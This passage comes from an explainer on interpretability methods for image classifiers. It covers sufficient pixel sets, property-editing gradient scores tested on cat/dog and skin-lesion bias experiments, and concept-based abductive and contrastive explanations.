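The main advantage is a specific claim that anyone with the network can check in two runs, one on the chosen pixels alone and one on the rest of the image. A heat map can't be checked this way until someone chooses a threshold. Only the claim that the set of pixels is minimal remains hard to verify.

But the result holds for one replacement value, and the problem of strange images is severe here because a sufficient set may leave 97% of the canvas masked. If the fully masked canvas gets the label P, even the empty set is sufficient under the definition. A small sufficient set shows which pixels can trigger the label under those conditions, but not that the network relied on them in the full photograph.

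The later version of Kelly and Chockler's paper gives a stricter definition that requires the set to produce P in every image from a chosen range of partly masked images. If that range includes every possible masking, the definition rules out cases like the ladybug that became an eft when a few more pixels appeared, and it guarantees that a sufficient set shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If the two sets shared no pixels, one could mask the necessary set and keep the sufficient one, and the network would have to both return P and not return P for the same image. ReX's basic search does not apply this test.

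Several valid answers are inconvenient for a user who wants one picture, but they also provide information about the network. A report should give the replacement value, the number of searches and every set found, because a person who sees four possible sets for a starfish could otherwise choose the one that looks most convincing.

### Changing properties instead of pixels

A set of pixels still has to be interpreted. If it covers a dog's coat, the network may have used the colour, the texture or the outline. Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, instead choose a property such as fur colour and change it in small steps. An image-editing model follows a text instruction, and a setting called the guidance scale controls how strongly. Their score is the average size of the slope of the network's output $F$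 over $n$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\nabla_x F(I_{x_i})\right|$$

where $I_{x_i}$ is the image with the property set to $x_i$. Taking the absolute value keeps rises and falls from cancelling out. For example, a network that estimates age might give a higher age as brown hair turns grey, then a lower one as it turns platinum blonde.

The researchers trained three networks to tell cats from dogs: one on ordinary data, one on only dark cats and light dogs, and one on only light cats and dark dogs. They then darkened either the fur or the background in a photograph of a light-furred dog.

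| Training data | Score for fur | Label changes with fur | Score for background | Label changes with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | No | 0.00060 | No |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | Yes | 0.00006 | No |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | Yes | 0.00013 | No |

Label changes separate the biased networks from the ordinary one much better than the score does. All six effects, even the background effect of 0.00006, passed a significance test that compares the score with its value after the steps are shuffled. Significance here shows that the output changes systematically with the property, but the effect may still be too small to matter. The scores for fur differed more clearly when averaged over photographs of dark-furred cats, at 0.0015 for the ordinary network and 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased ones.

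Penzel and Denzler also used their score to predict whether an edit would change the label. On the two biased networks, it was right 84% and 82% of the time, while the best of six heat-map methods reached 68% and 67%. The comparison is uneven, because the score is computed from the network's outputs during the edit, which also determine whether the label changes. The heat-map methods had to predict the change from the difference between the maps before and after the edit.

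The experiment on skin lesions is more convincing. Harmless moles in one set of training images often had coloured patches beside them, so a network could learn to treat a patch as a sign that a mole is harmless. When the researchers gradually blended patches into images of melanoma, the ResNet18 trained on that set began, on average, to classify the melanomas as harmless. Its score was 0.00531, compared with 0.00061 for a network trained without patches.

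Recording the margin at each step could let edits of this kind also answer "Why P, rather than Q?" But the user has to think of the property first, and the editing model may change something else along with it. Penzel and Denzler report such failed edits and note that people can inspect the pictures. Inspection would catch a second bird, but perhaps not a subtle change of texture.

### Erasing concepts inside the network

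In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) combine searching for sets with naming properties by searching over concepts such as "harbour" or "forest". They represent each concept as a direction in the network's internal representation. To find that direction, they pass captions through CLIP, a model trained on images and text, and map the results to the network. They erase a concept by removing the representation's component in that direction.

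An *abductive* explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the label when any of the others are erased. A *contrastive* explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the label. As with Kelly and Chockler's sets, the new label can be any other class.

Checking every combination of concepts would take exponentially many runs. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that once the network reproduces the label, restoring another concept never changes it, so they can test each candidate set with a single run. They report evidence for this assumption in the networks they used, but it is a strong one, and the ladybug example shows that its equivalent for pixels can fail.

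The experiments tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on everyday objects and satellite images, and measured how often each explanation occurred across a collection of images. A few short explanations covered most of the images, and also applied to new images on which the network behaved in the same way. For some photographs of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, which suggests that the network can recognise a ship by its surroundings.

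That reading depends on what the direction called "harbour" contains. Ships and harbours appear together in many captions and photographs, so the direction may carry part of the evidence for the ship. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge that erasing one concept can alter the strength of others. Editing the harbour out of the photograph but leaving the ship would test whether the network uses the surroundings.
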